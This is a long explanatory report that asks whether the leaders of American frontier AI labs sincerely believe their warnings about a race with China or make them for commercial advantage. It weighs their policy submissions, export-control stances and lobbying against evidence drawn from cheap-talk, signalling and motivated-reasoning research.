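# Do frontier AI labs believe their own warnings about China? Conviction and commercial interest

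## What do the labs' leaders say about China, and why is their sincerity doubted?

The heads of the largest American AI companies have argued for years that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China in AI. They have made the case to Congress, in newspaper columns and in long essays, usually in support of policies they want the government to adopt. Critics answer that those policies bring the companies money, government contracts or lighter regulation, and some doubt that the leaders believe what they say.

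In this report, "the China argument" means the claim that the US, or democracies together, must lead China in AI, and that the government should therefore adopt some policy. It is a form of techno-nationalism, the view that a country's security and standing depend on its own firms leading in a technology.

### The companies

Five American companies are the main frontier labs, meaning developers of the most capable AI models. They differ in how they make money and in what they do with a model's weights, the numbers set during training. A company keeps a closed model's weights on its own servers and charges for access, whereas anyone can download, run and modify a model released with open weights.

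- OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, sells ChatGPT subscriptions and access to its models. Microsoft has put $13 billion into it, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Its main models are closed, though it released open-weight ones in August 2025.
- Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, sells its closed Claude models, with coding tools driving much of its growth. Amazon and Google are among its backers. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, as Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*, reported, and in October it filed to go public, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.
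- Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose advertising and cloud businesses pay for it. Its Gemini models are closed, and it also publishes smaller open-weight models called Gemma.
- Meta, led by Mark Zuckerberg, lives on advertising. It made its name in AI with the open-weight Llama models and has since built closed ones too.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sells the Grok chatbot and draws on Musk's other businesses and private investors. It keeps its newest models closed and has released the weights of some older ones.

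Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, is also outspoken in this debate. Nvidia is not a frontier lab, but it designs most of the chips that the labs train their models on.

### Three versions of the argument

Some leaders say that whoever reaches AGI first will gain lasting dominance. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, called AGI "a weakly defined term" before telling senators that OpenAI expected to reach it during President Trump's time in office.

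Amodei makes the fullest case for the dominance claim in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written days after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to American models at lower cost. He argued that training a model of any given quality gets cheaper each year, but companies spend the savings on smarter models, so total spending keeps rising. He expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips, but Chinese companies could not make comparable ones in such numbers and would have them only if someone sold or smuggled them in.

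Amodei then described two possible worlds. If China gets the chips, both countries have powerful AI, and China may pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If it doesn't, only the US and its allies have such systems for a while, and because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He called this a possibility and said it was unclear whether the one-sided world would last. This reasoning supports strict export controls, the US rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, above all to China.

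Another worry is what an authoritarian state would do with powerful AI. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei wrote that his main fear was of such governments building stronger AI than America's and using it "to achieve permanent military superiority" or to repress their own people more deeply than ever. Two years earlier, Altman wrote in a *Washington Post* column that the world would get either a democratic AI or an authoritarian one, and that "there is no third option" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). This worry doesn't depend on anyone building AGI or on a lead that compounds, because a government with good enough drones and surveillance could do the harm without either.

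Amodei again asked for chip controls, and also for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation takes far less computing power than training from scratch, so in his view it lets Chinese companies partly escape the chip rules and come within a few months of the American frontier. He also wanted mandatory safety testing to address a separate concern, that anyone might misuse a capable model or lose control of it. He thought this would eventually need Beijing's cooperation, and that Beijing might have reason to cooperate on biological weapons. He argued that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would do nothing about the main danger, because the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given directly to the Chinese army.

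The remaining version is about market share, and its aim is for the world to run on American technology instead of Chinese. Altman told senators in May 2025 that he wanted "the entire U.S. stack", from chips to applications, used as widely as possible around the world, PBS reported. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) expresses the same idea, with AI built "on US-led rails" and models as "a form of soft power". David Sacks, a venture investor who was then the White House's AI czar, defined winning the race in much the same way.

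If that is what winning means, the government should help American firms sell abroad. Altman backed scrapping the AI diffusion rule, a Biden-era regulation that limited chip exports to much of the world, though he accepted that some constraints should remain, according to a hearing summary by Tiber Creek Group (2025). Sacks went further and argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to perfect its own. This is nearly the opposite of Amodei's position. People who expect AGI soon tend to see a shipment of Nvidia chips to Shanghai as arming a rival at the decisive moment, while those who don't tend to see it as keeping a customer dependent. According to Transformer's history of the race story, Biden's officials worried about AGI and restricted China's chip supply, while several of Trump's doubted that AGI was near and turned to exports.

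In practice, the labs mix these versions. In his 2025 testimony, Altman described a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI and, a few paragraphs later, OpenAI's plan to build data centers for friendly governments. A May 2026 paper on China from Anthropic refers to democracies leading in both "development and deployment". By October 2026, Altman was telling Politico that he wanted America to lead but disliked chip controls meant to benefit only Americans. He said that model weights can travel over a network, so blocking hardware would not solve the long-run problem. Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese digest of the interview, took its headline from that position.

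Sacks and Amodei also disagree about regulation at home. Sacks opposes a federal agency to test AI models because, in the words Kahn quoted, it would "handicap the U.S. relative to China". Amodei, who fears a Chinese lead at least as much, wants the tests.

### Who believes them, and who doesn't

The conviction explanation is that leaders make the China argument because they believe it. They say this about themselves, naturally. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put it in personal terms when he appeared before a House committee: Clark (2025) described himself as an immigrant who became a citizen "because I truly believe in America's founding values". Amodei says he has held his views on authoritarian AI consistently for many years. Some of the industry's critics accept part of this. Transformer's article, which is hostile to the race story as a whole, grants that some of its advocates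 are true believers with legitimate concerns. (Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation with close links to Anthropic, which is worth knowing when reading its verdicts on rival labs.)

The commercial explanation is that leaders make the argument because it serves their company. The journalist Robert Wright has pressed it hardest against OpenAI. He thinks warning of a Chinese threat is a good way to get federal subsidies and hold off regulation, including through preemption, in which a federal law would override state AI laws. Wright calls this a hypothesis and says he cannot know what Altman is thinking. As a rough test, Wright (2025), in *Sam Altman Indicted by ChatGPT*, gave ChatGPT the policy submissions that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had sent to the Trump administration. He asked it to rank the three companies by how much they stressed beating China and by how much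 government help they sought. OpenAI came first on both lists.

The exercise is clever, but it is weak evidence. It covers only three companies and relies on one chatbot's reading of their documents. The bigger problem is that the result fits either explanation, because a company whose leaders sincerely feared China would also talk about China a lot and ask for a lot of help.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, made a broader case in 2023 that industry lobbyists and their allies were using the race with China to argue against antitrust bills and privacy law, and for public funding of large-scale AI. It called the argument against antitrust "cynically promoted". Most of its examples involve older giants such as Meta and Google and their trade groups, so they are weaker evidence about Altman or Amodei. A criticism that applies more directly to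 OpenAI is about sales. When the company launched its program of overseas data centers in May 2025, Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that expansion abroad was one key to making OpenAI's huge investments pay off. Hendrix (2025), writing in Tech Policy Press, described the company as "wrapping itself in the American flag". A later opinion piece, Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026), is blunter and treats fear of China as a way to sell the building of data centers to a skeptical public.

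Sacks also alleges self-interest, but he accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means getting rules shaped to serve the firms they are supposed to govern. He says Amodei uses fear of AI to win regulation so demanding that only Anthropic can easily comply, forcing out startups and open-weight developers. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks said the danger to America's lead comes from "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". By September, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), he was telling both companies to slow down and to stop asking for anything in return. Sacks makes the China argument himself, so he is objecting to the safety rules Anthropic attaches to it. Transformer lists him as an investor in Meta, Amazon and xAI, so he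 also has money at stake.

The critics disagree about what the companies want. Wright and the AI Now Institute think the companies use the China argument to avoid regulation, while Sacks thinks Anthropic wants more regulation. The Decoder found that some of Anthropic's critics accused it of stoking fear to limit competition, while others pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with the defense contractor Palantir. These charges could all be true of different companies or policies, but a general accusation of profit-seeking is too vague to check unless the critic specifies how the company would profit. For example, a finding that Anthropic lobbies for strict testing would support Sacks and count against anyone who thinks the company talks about China to win deregulation.

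In response to the charge of regulatory capture, Amodei wrote in August 2026 that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favor smaller competitors. He added that many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. This is a decent answer to concerns about startups, but a weaker one for large developers of open-weight models, which would exceed the thresholds and face the tests. Accused of wanting Chinese open models banned to protect Anthropic's business, Amodei said the company had never advocated such a ban. He wrote that a ban would shield American companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". He does want a crackdown on distillation, which he defends on security grounds but which would also hold back some of the same Chinese competitors.

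OpenAI defends itself more by appealing to its mission. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be", and when OpenAI launched its overseas program, it said that working closely with the US government was the best way to advance democratic AI. Altman has also cast suspicion on his competitor. In the interview that Huxiu summarized, he said it was an unacceptable trade to have one San Francisco lab control the technology and hand out its benefits. He also conceded that the industry had botched public trust.

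### Belief that happens to pay

A third possibility is that the leaders' belief is motivated, meaning that they sincerely hold it, but partly because it is convenient. An executive with a motivated belief about China isn't lying, and would say the same thing in private. But the executive may, without intending to, quickly accept news that a Chinese lab has caught up and look hard for flaws in news that Beijing has other priorities. Transformer's article describes the race story as now so familiar that many influential people in Silicon Valley and Washington take it as fact.

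Belief and interest can also coincide because people who think AGI will decide the balance of power are unusually likely to found companies that build it. The company then profits from a belief its founders already held, but an outsider who sees both the belief and the interest can't tell which produced the other.

Some leaders may well be more sincere than others. Wright, though cynical about OpenAI, finds Amodei's hawkishness "more genuinely ideological" than Altman's. A leader may also be sincere about one claim but not another. Altman could sincerely think that Beijing would use AI for repression, yet be opportunistic in telling senators that foreign investment in OpenAI's data centers is part of the remedy.

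Whether the leaders are sincere is also a separate question from whether their claims are true. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". That criticism would apply even if Amodei were completely sincere. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, would drop the question of motive, because talk about the character of chief executives takes the place of talk about regulating their companies. She has a point where the facts are public, but often they aren't. Altman says, for example, that OpenAI's best unreleased model is far stronger than any Chinese company's best model, and officials who set chip policy partly on such statements have to decide how far to trust him.

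## What evidence could separate belief from interest?

To judge whether an AI company's chief executive believes a warning about China, officials can compare how likely the executive would be to give it if they believed it and if they only wanted the policy it supports. If the two likelihoods are about the same, the warning is no evidence about motive, however often the executive repeats it.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of conviction against commercial interest by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if conviction is the right explanation divided by its probability if interest is. The following figures are invented. If a lab leader's speech about beating China is 90% likely on either explanation, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If the same leader does something that is 60% likely on conviction and 20% likely on interest, the ratio is 3. Someone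 who began at even odds moves to 3 to 1, a 75% chance of conviction. A skeptic who began at 1 to 4 (20%) moves to 3 to 4, or about 43%, and can reasonably remain a skeptic.

Inaction is also evidence. On the same figures, a lab has a 40% chance of not acting if it is moved by conviction and an 80% chance if it is moved by interest, so inaction halves the odds of conviction over interest. Likelihood ratios from several acts multiply only if the acts are independent, so three sacrifices that all followed from one decision count as roughly one.

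### Why talk is cheap

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, nobody can verify it and it doesn't bind the speaker. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains its value with the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, while the employer doesn't. If low ability would leave her overwhelmed in a hard job and high ability would leave her bored in an easy one, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can simply ask. But if the hard job pays better and the employer can't easily monitor performance, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

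A lab leader who asks senators for subsidies or lighter rules is in much the same position as the applicant who wants the better-paid job, because the company gains if the senators worry about China, whether or not its leader does.

The match isn't perfect, though. Farrell and Rabin also consider an applicant who wants to exaggerate somewhat but not wildly, because she doesn't want a job she can't handle. The employer can then trust a rough statement from her, though not a precise one. An American executive who would also suffer from a badly misjudged China policy is partly in that position, so a broad warning may be informative even if a precise estimate of China's lag in months is not. Farrell and Rabin also concede that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should.

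### Five tests

Better evidence has to come from cases where the two explanations predict different results. Five comparisons are worth making, though each has a confounder, something else that could produce the same result.

The timing of a leader's warnings could help separate belief from interest. Warnings about China made before they could help the company are hard to explain by interest, while those that began in the month they became useful in Washington are easier to explain that way. But the same news can affect both belief and interest. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 gave sincere hawks new grounds for alarm and gave companies a better pitch. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, had a similar difficulty, since doubt about global warming was once reasonable. They excused doubts that warming was real in documents up to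 1990, and doubts that humans caused it up to 1995, the years when the UN's climate panel reached those conclusions. A fair timeline of the labs' statements also needs to allow for what was reasonable to believe at the time.

**Consistency between audiences.** If a leader tells Congress one thing and colleagues another, at least one audience isn't hearing what the leader believes. ExxonMobil had denied suppressing climate research, accused its critics of cherry-picking and invited the public to read its documents. Supran and Oreskes compared 187 of them. After allowing for reasonable doubt, they found that 80% of the internal documents and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that climate change is real and human-caused. Only 12% of the company's paid editorials in the *New York Times* did, while 81% expressed doubt. The internal documents end in 1995 and the editorials run to 2004,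 but the pattern held when Supran and Oreskes compared only the overlapping years.

Speakers may want to impress private listeners too. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) show in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that private talk can be less honest than public talk. For example, a firm wants bond raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it is poor, so neither should believe what the firm tells them privately. When the firm must tell both the same thing, exaggerating to one would hurt it with the other, so the statement may be credible. A lab might likewise be tempted to tell investors that it is far ahead of China and senators that its lead is small. An internal memo that isn't meant to win anyone over is therefore better evidence than an investor pitch, and testimony that investors also hear may be better evidence than what the lab would tell either group privately.

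One test is whether a lab's leaders apply their principles consistently. A leader who objects to autocrats having powerful AI should also object when the autocrat is friendly and has money to invest, which is why the labs' deals with Gulf monarchies matter. An exception made only where it is profitable suggests that the principle isn't driving the decision. But a leader who fears a rival superpower, rather than autocracy in general, can sell to Abu Dhabi without contradiction. The deals are therefore stronger evidence of inconsistency if the leader framed the China argument in terms of "democracies" rather than "America".

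**Variation between firms.** All the labs see roughly the same news from China, so if their positions line up with how each makes money, interest is the natural explanation. Climate policy offers a precedent. A growing number of firms lobby for carbon rules that raise their own costs, and Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, explains that such rules shift market share toward firms that can adapt cheaply. But belief could produce the same pattern among the labs, because founders choose businesses to suit their beliefs. Someone who thinks open weights are dangerous, for example, might build a company that sells closed models. There are also only five frontier labs, and they differ in many ways besides their business models, so it is easy to find a pattern that means little.

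**Costly signals.** A costly signal is an act that reveals a belief because someone without the belief wouldn't accept the cost. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon argues that a state's leaders can send one by tying their hands, for example with a public threat that will embarrass them if they back down, or by sinking costs, for example by mobilizing troops. A brief on AI from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, adds costs incurred in installments, such as continuing verification, and costs incurred up front that can later be recouped. By analogy, a lab could tie its hands by publicly promising never to serve a certain kind of customer, or sink a cost by giving up existing revenue.

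How much such an act reveals depends on what a bluffer would have done. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reassure rivals that it won't use powerful AI to destroy them. They point out that if the eventual prize is large enough, an aggressive state would make sacrifices to appear restrained, wait until it had the advantage and then break its word. Similarly, a company that hopes to dominate a trillion-dollar market might give up a few hundred million dollars for the sake of its reputation, whether or not it believes its own warnings. Patell and Guest also note that intentions and leaders change. A sacrifice is therefore better evidence of what a leader believed at the time than of what the same leader believes three years later.

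The main problem with treating a cost as evidence of belief is that the lab may also benefit commercially. A safety rule that costs Anthropic money may cost its competitors more, as with the carbon rules Kennard studied. The relevant figure is the net loss the lab's leader expected at the time, which outsiders rarely know.

### When moral and commercial advocates want the same rule

In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Bruce Yandle recalled his surprise, when he was reviewing proposed federal regulations, at meeting industry representatives who feared he would get rid of costly rules. He concluded that companies often want regulation because it protects them from competition. The title refers to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers like them because they shut down legal competitors for a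 day. Yandle argued that the most successful campaigns of this sort have a real public concern behind them.

Chip controls and safety tests could both attract such a coalition of people who fear Chinese surveillance or dangerous models and people who want fewer competitors. Finding the bootleggers doesn't prove that the Baptists are lying, since the theory predicts that both will be there. It is a theory of why some rules pass and last, and Yandle called it "perhaps novel but crude" in a retrospective. It is even harder to apply to the labs, because a chief executive can be both Baptist and bootlegger, who are different people in the original story.

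### How interest becomes belief

*The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning* (Epley and Gilovich, 2016) stresses that people have to reason their way to a motivated belief and can't simply decide to believe what suits them. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) describes some of the ways they do this: avoiding sources that may hold bad news, explaining away the bad news that does arrive, and treating their own past choices as impartial evidence. Intelligence doesn't protect people from this. In work the paper reviews, people who scored highest on tests of reflection and numeracy were more prone to self-serving reasoning on charged subjects such as climate change and gun control, though less prone to it on neutral ones. Bénabou and Tirole also suggest that advocates in particular might come to believe their own case because being convinced helps them convince others.

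Debating tournaments offer an unusually clean test of whether having to argue a position changes what people believe, because the organizers assign sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four competitions. After 15 minutes of preparation, and before anyone had spoken, debaters thought that facts convenient to their side were more likely to be true and that their side had the stronger case, even though they could earn money for accurate answers. The effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly a fifth of the average effect in laboratory studies. Neither an hour of hearing the other side nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy clearly removed them. The shift is modest, but it came after only 15 minutes of preparing a position the debaters hadn't chosen, whereas lab leaders have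 argued theirs for years.

This limits what the audience test can show. Suppose a private memo repeats the public warning, and (inventing numbers again) that this is 90% likely if the leader is sincerely convinced, 85% if the belief is motivated by interest, and 20% if the leader is lying. The memo is then strong evidence against lying, but it barely distinguishes conviction from motivated belief, since 0.9/0.85 is only about 1.06. A better way to tell those two apart is to watch how the leader responds to inconvenient news. Bénabou and Tirole report that people invested in a belief respond properly to good news but too little to bad news, and that such beliefs change with how much harm they do the people who hold them. Here, that means checking whether an executive's estimate of China's strength ever falls after a Chinese lab releases a weak model.

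The debaters also show that a sincere belief can be wrong. Two teams given opposite sides came to disagree, sincerely, about the same checkable fact, and a coin toss in effect decided which way each team would lean. Self-serving beliefs can also be right. For example, a firm that lobbies for carbon limits because they will hurt its rivals may be correct that the world needs them.

### A survey of technology founders

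Political scientists have tried something close to a controlled test on technology entrepreneurs, though nobody has run one on the heads of the AI labs. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019) asked whether founders' politics follow their financial interests or values they bring into the industry.

In February 2017, researchers contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They received 691 responses (16%) and excluded 88 people who were neither US citizens nor residents. They also surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public for comparison. Most of the founders were millionaires, yet 83% supported higher taxes on people earning over $1 million a year. Their views on regulation resembled those of Republican donors, and 82% wanted the government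 to make it easier to fire workers. When asked to choose among four combinations of positions on redistribution and regulation, 60% of founders favored taxing the wealthy to fund social programs but not tightly regulating business, compared with 35% of Democratic donors and 21% of Republican donors.

Simple self-interest doesn't easily explain founders' support for higher taxes on themselves, but it could explain their opposition to regulation. So Broockman and colleagues ran a version of the consistency-between-cases test. They asked half of each sample whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares at busy times, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93% defended Uber and 96% defended the florists, in whom they had no stake. Among the public, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans thought the florists' price increase was unfair.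 The founders were also more opposed than Democrats to regulating finance, health insurance and oil, and the gap was not significantly wider for technology products.

Broockman and colleagues then tried something like the timing test on Stanford undergraduates who hadn't yet made any money. Among computer science majors, 57% chose the founders' favorite combination, compared with 39% of biology majors, though the researchers acknowledge that students can anticipate their future interests. On labor unions, however, the computer science students resembled other Democrats, while 74% of the founders wanted unions to have less influence, so the founders may well have come to that view by becoming employers.

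The survey is good evidence that business leaders can hold convenient views for reasons other than convenience, but it is doubtful how far this applies to Altman or Amodei. A typical respondent ran a company of about 100 people or fewer and was answering a questionnaire that could not win them a contract or subsidy. Broockman and colleagues based their case on questions that did not concern China or chip exports, and the founders' general outlook was far from nationalist: 87% thought free trade agreements were a good thing, and 56% wanted more immigration. If the labs' leaders shared that outlook in 2017, something else must explain their techno-nationalism, and new evidence about China could do so as easily as new incentives. The founders also gave up nothing by defending florists. A case where conviction conflicts with the industry's interest would reveal most about a lab's leader, and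 Broockman and colleagues left that to future research.

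## What do the companies stand to gain from the argument?

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what to put in its AI Action Plan, a program of federal AI policy. The labs replied in March with long lists of requests and reasons, which are the clearest record of what they hoped to get from Washington. They stood to gain government contracts, lighter regulation and capital for data centers. The amounts of money at stake differ so much that it matters which benefit a critic has in mind.

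### What OpenAI asked for

Lehane (2025), then OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed the company's 15-page submission. He described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and made five requests. His warning about China supports some of these requests much better than others.

The argument is weakest on copyright. OpenAI wanted the government to defend its freedom to train models on copyrighted work under fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Lehane argued that Chinese developers will use the material whatever the law says, and that if American companies can't, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* called it absurd to suggest that America would immediately lose if companies had to pay for data. (The writer disclosed having a partner at Anthropic and a podcast with the *New York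 Times*, which is suing OpenAI.) Lehane's argument is about access, which a paid license also gives. He would have to show that licensing would cost enough or take long enough to give China the lead, and he offered no estimate of either. OpenAI would gain by paying less for data and having a stronger defense in court.

OpenAI also asked for relief from state AI laws. Lehane counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had proposed that year. Under his plan, companies working with a federal office would get liability protection, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. He argued that such rules help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. That difference is real, especially for open-weight models that anyone can download. But the same reasoning counts against any American rule, including a federal one, and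 OpenAI wanted the federal scheme to be "purely voluntary". A company that feared China and also wanted safety testing could have asked for a single mandatory national standard.

Lehane described export policy in the terms of a sales plan. He called the whole world except China and its few allies the "total addressable market", and the countries that would prefer to build on American technology the "serviceable" part. He proposed keeping the three tiers of countries in Biden's AI diffusion rule, but moving more countries into the top tier and ending the caps on how much computing power they could buy. China would stay cut off, and Washington would coordinate bans on Huawei's chips abroad. Anyone who thinks the race is about market share would want roughly these policies, but so would a company that simply wanted more customers.

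Lehane supported government backing for data centers through purchase commitments, guarantees, tax credits and loans. He also wanted a national security waiver from environmental review and priority orders for scarce equipment such as gas turbines and transformers. He argued that without this support, global investment would go to projects "backed and shaped by the CCP".

Lehane barely mentioned China in the last request, for faster government adoption of AI. His summary cited Beijing's adoption targets, but his detailed proposals are about procurement. He complained that federal security approval takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the private sector, and asked for temporary waivers, quicker clearances and money for custom models trained on classified data. Transformer reported that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, but the claim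 about every proposal is true only if one counts the summary.

### What the other companies asked for

Google wanted many of the same things and hardly mentioned China. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), the company asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models, copyright exceptions for training, more energy and easier federal procurement. It complained that the diffusion rule put disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers, and it didn't want developers held responsible when customers misuse their models. It referred to "a global AI competition" but named China only in a passage on patents, where it noted that Chinese holders' US patent grants had risen by over 30% in a year and asked the government to preserve a procedure for challenging bad patents.

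Anthropic (2025) used China to support different requests. It wanted to stop sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and to require countries at high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. The diffusion rule let buyers in middle-tier countries order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review, and Anthropic wanted a lower limit. It also asked for more money for enforcement and for a federal team able to test powerful foreign and domestic models. To support the request for testing, it reported that DeepSeek's R1 model had answered most of Anthropic's questions about making biological weapons.

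Anthropic asked for nothing on copyright or preemption, although authors were suing it too. It could still benefit from the copyright request that OpenAI and Google were already making, because any ruling that training is fair use would help Anthropic as well. Its own commercial requests were for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and for the government to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video and add AI to it. It argued that American developers might move abroad without the new power, and the articles it cited about authoritarian countries offering cheap energy were about the Middle East.

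Meta's priority was to keep the government from restricting open weights. In a passage that Platformer quoted, Meta wrote that export controls on open models would let companies like DeepSeek "set the AI standard on which the world builds". Meta also wanted federal agencies to use open models wherever possible and the president to issue an executive order declaring training on public data to be fair use, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*. Platformer pointed out that Meta and OpenAI were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before DeepSeek was widely known.

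Google's submission is the most useful for judging the others because Google asked for preemption, fair use and cheaper power with almost no reference to China. A frontier lab could want all three for ordinary business reasons, so fear of China isn't needed to explain OpenAI's requests. OpenAI may have emphasized China so heavily because Lehane and his colleagues were more worried than Google, or because they expected the argument to work on this administration. Every company was also writing for officials who had asked how to preserve American dominance, which would have encouraged even sincere applicants to talk about rivals.

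The companies got much of what they wanted. According to Transformer, the plan the White House published in July 2025 called for faster approval of AI infrastructure, discouraged state AI regulation and sped up government purchasing. Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission, but that strict export controls and transparency standards were still needed.

### Capital for data centers

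OpenAI was warning about investment before DeepSeek's success. In November 2024, it wrote that global funds held an estimated $175 billion that could go to American-backed projects instead of Chinese ones (OpenAI, 2024). On January 13, 2025, its economic blueprint, *AI in America* (OpenAI, 2025), warned more starkly that if the US failed to attract the money, the funds "will flow to China-backed projects" and strengthen the Communist Party's global influence. By March, Lehane was referring to "hundreds of billions of dollars".

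OpenAI stated this as a certainty and gave little support for it. On the page explaining the claim, the only source it linked was its own infrastructure paper from the previous October. It didn't name the funds or explain why the money would otherwise go to Chinese projects rather than to Europe, the Gulf or something other than AI. It was more specific in its request for "federal backstops", including government commitments to buy what new infrastructure produced and support for its borrowing, because private markets might not be able to pay for everything AI needed. Lehane told Fox News that America's lead "is not guaranteed" and that many of the blueprint's policies were designed to keep that lead.

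By the fall, OpenAI's argument had moved to electricity. In September, OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) introduced an "Electron Gap" with China, and on October 27 Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House science office about how to close it. China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, and the US only 51. Lehane proposed a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year. He also wanted Congress to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit for chip factories, to AI servers, grid equipment and AI data centers. Under the words "Counter the PRC", he asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, especially where China was distorting markets such as copper and rare earths.

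OpenAI would have benefited from some of these measures much more than others. The loans and guarantees in the letter were for suppliers. The power target was ten times the total capacity that OpenAI had committed to build under Stargate, its data center program, so most of the electricity would have gone to other users. The tax credit was worth much more to OpenAI, because the company and its partners were building data centers. Lehane put their investment in the sites already announced at over $400 billion in three years. If all of that qualified, a credit of only 10% would be worth $40 billion, though OpenAI would share it with partners such as Oracle. Altman wrote that November that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. That is hard to reconcile with Lehane's support for "government offtake and guarantees" in March, but Altman's denial did not cover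 tax credits.

The October letter also weakens the blueprint's warning. Lehane wrote that Stargate was on a clear path to securing its full $500 billion by the end of 2025, ahead of schedule. A commitment is not the same as money received, but investors were willing to back American data centers with far more than the $175 billion that OpenAI had feared losing.

### Government contracts

Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, made the most conspicuous appeal of that winter. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, he bought a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". A code on the page linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang had also warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the US on AI. Scale had won a $249 million deal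 with the Defense Department in 2022, according to Transformer, so Wang was warning a customer about a threat that his product was supposed to meet. The advertisement came more than two years after that deal, but it could have helped Scale win the next one.

The frontier labs entered this market later. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI awards of up to $200 million each. Anthropic's award later led to a public dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI said in June that its revenue was running at about $10 billion a year, and Anthropic reported more than $5 billion in August. Even if the Pentagon had paid each lab the full amount within a year, that would have been about 2% of OpenAI's revenue and 4% of Anthropic's.

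The contracts look even smaller compared with investment. Transformer puts the Pentagon's entire AI budget request for 2024 at $1.8 billion. At the pace given in Lehane's October letter, OpenAI and its partners would spend that much on data centers about every five days.

Existing contracts are therefore too small to explain much of what the labs say about China, although they matter more to a company like Scale. Future contracts could be larger. In October Lehane proposed a "Classified Stargate", in which private investors and the government would build secret data centers for defense and intelligence work. Anthropic's plan to put AI into every federal office would also create a lot of business for whichever companies supplied it.

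The companies may also benefit less directly. The AI Now Institute argues that the idea of an arms race helps make AI companies too big and too strategically important to fail. If officials saw a lab that way, they might rescue it if it borrowed too much, and investors who expected a rescue would charge it less interest. That could be worth far more than any defense contract, but nobody can reliably estimate how much. The institute also notes that the race has costs for some American companies, since chip controls have closed a large market to Nvidia and angered Oracle.

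### Campaigns against state laws

Opponents of state AI laws have used the simplest form of the China argument, that regulation would let China get ahead. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, paid for a website telling Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 American Edge, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance "to surge ahead", Transformer reported. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation made much the same claim in Congress. The House passed the moratorium in May 2025, but it never became law.

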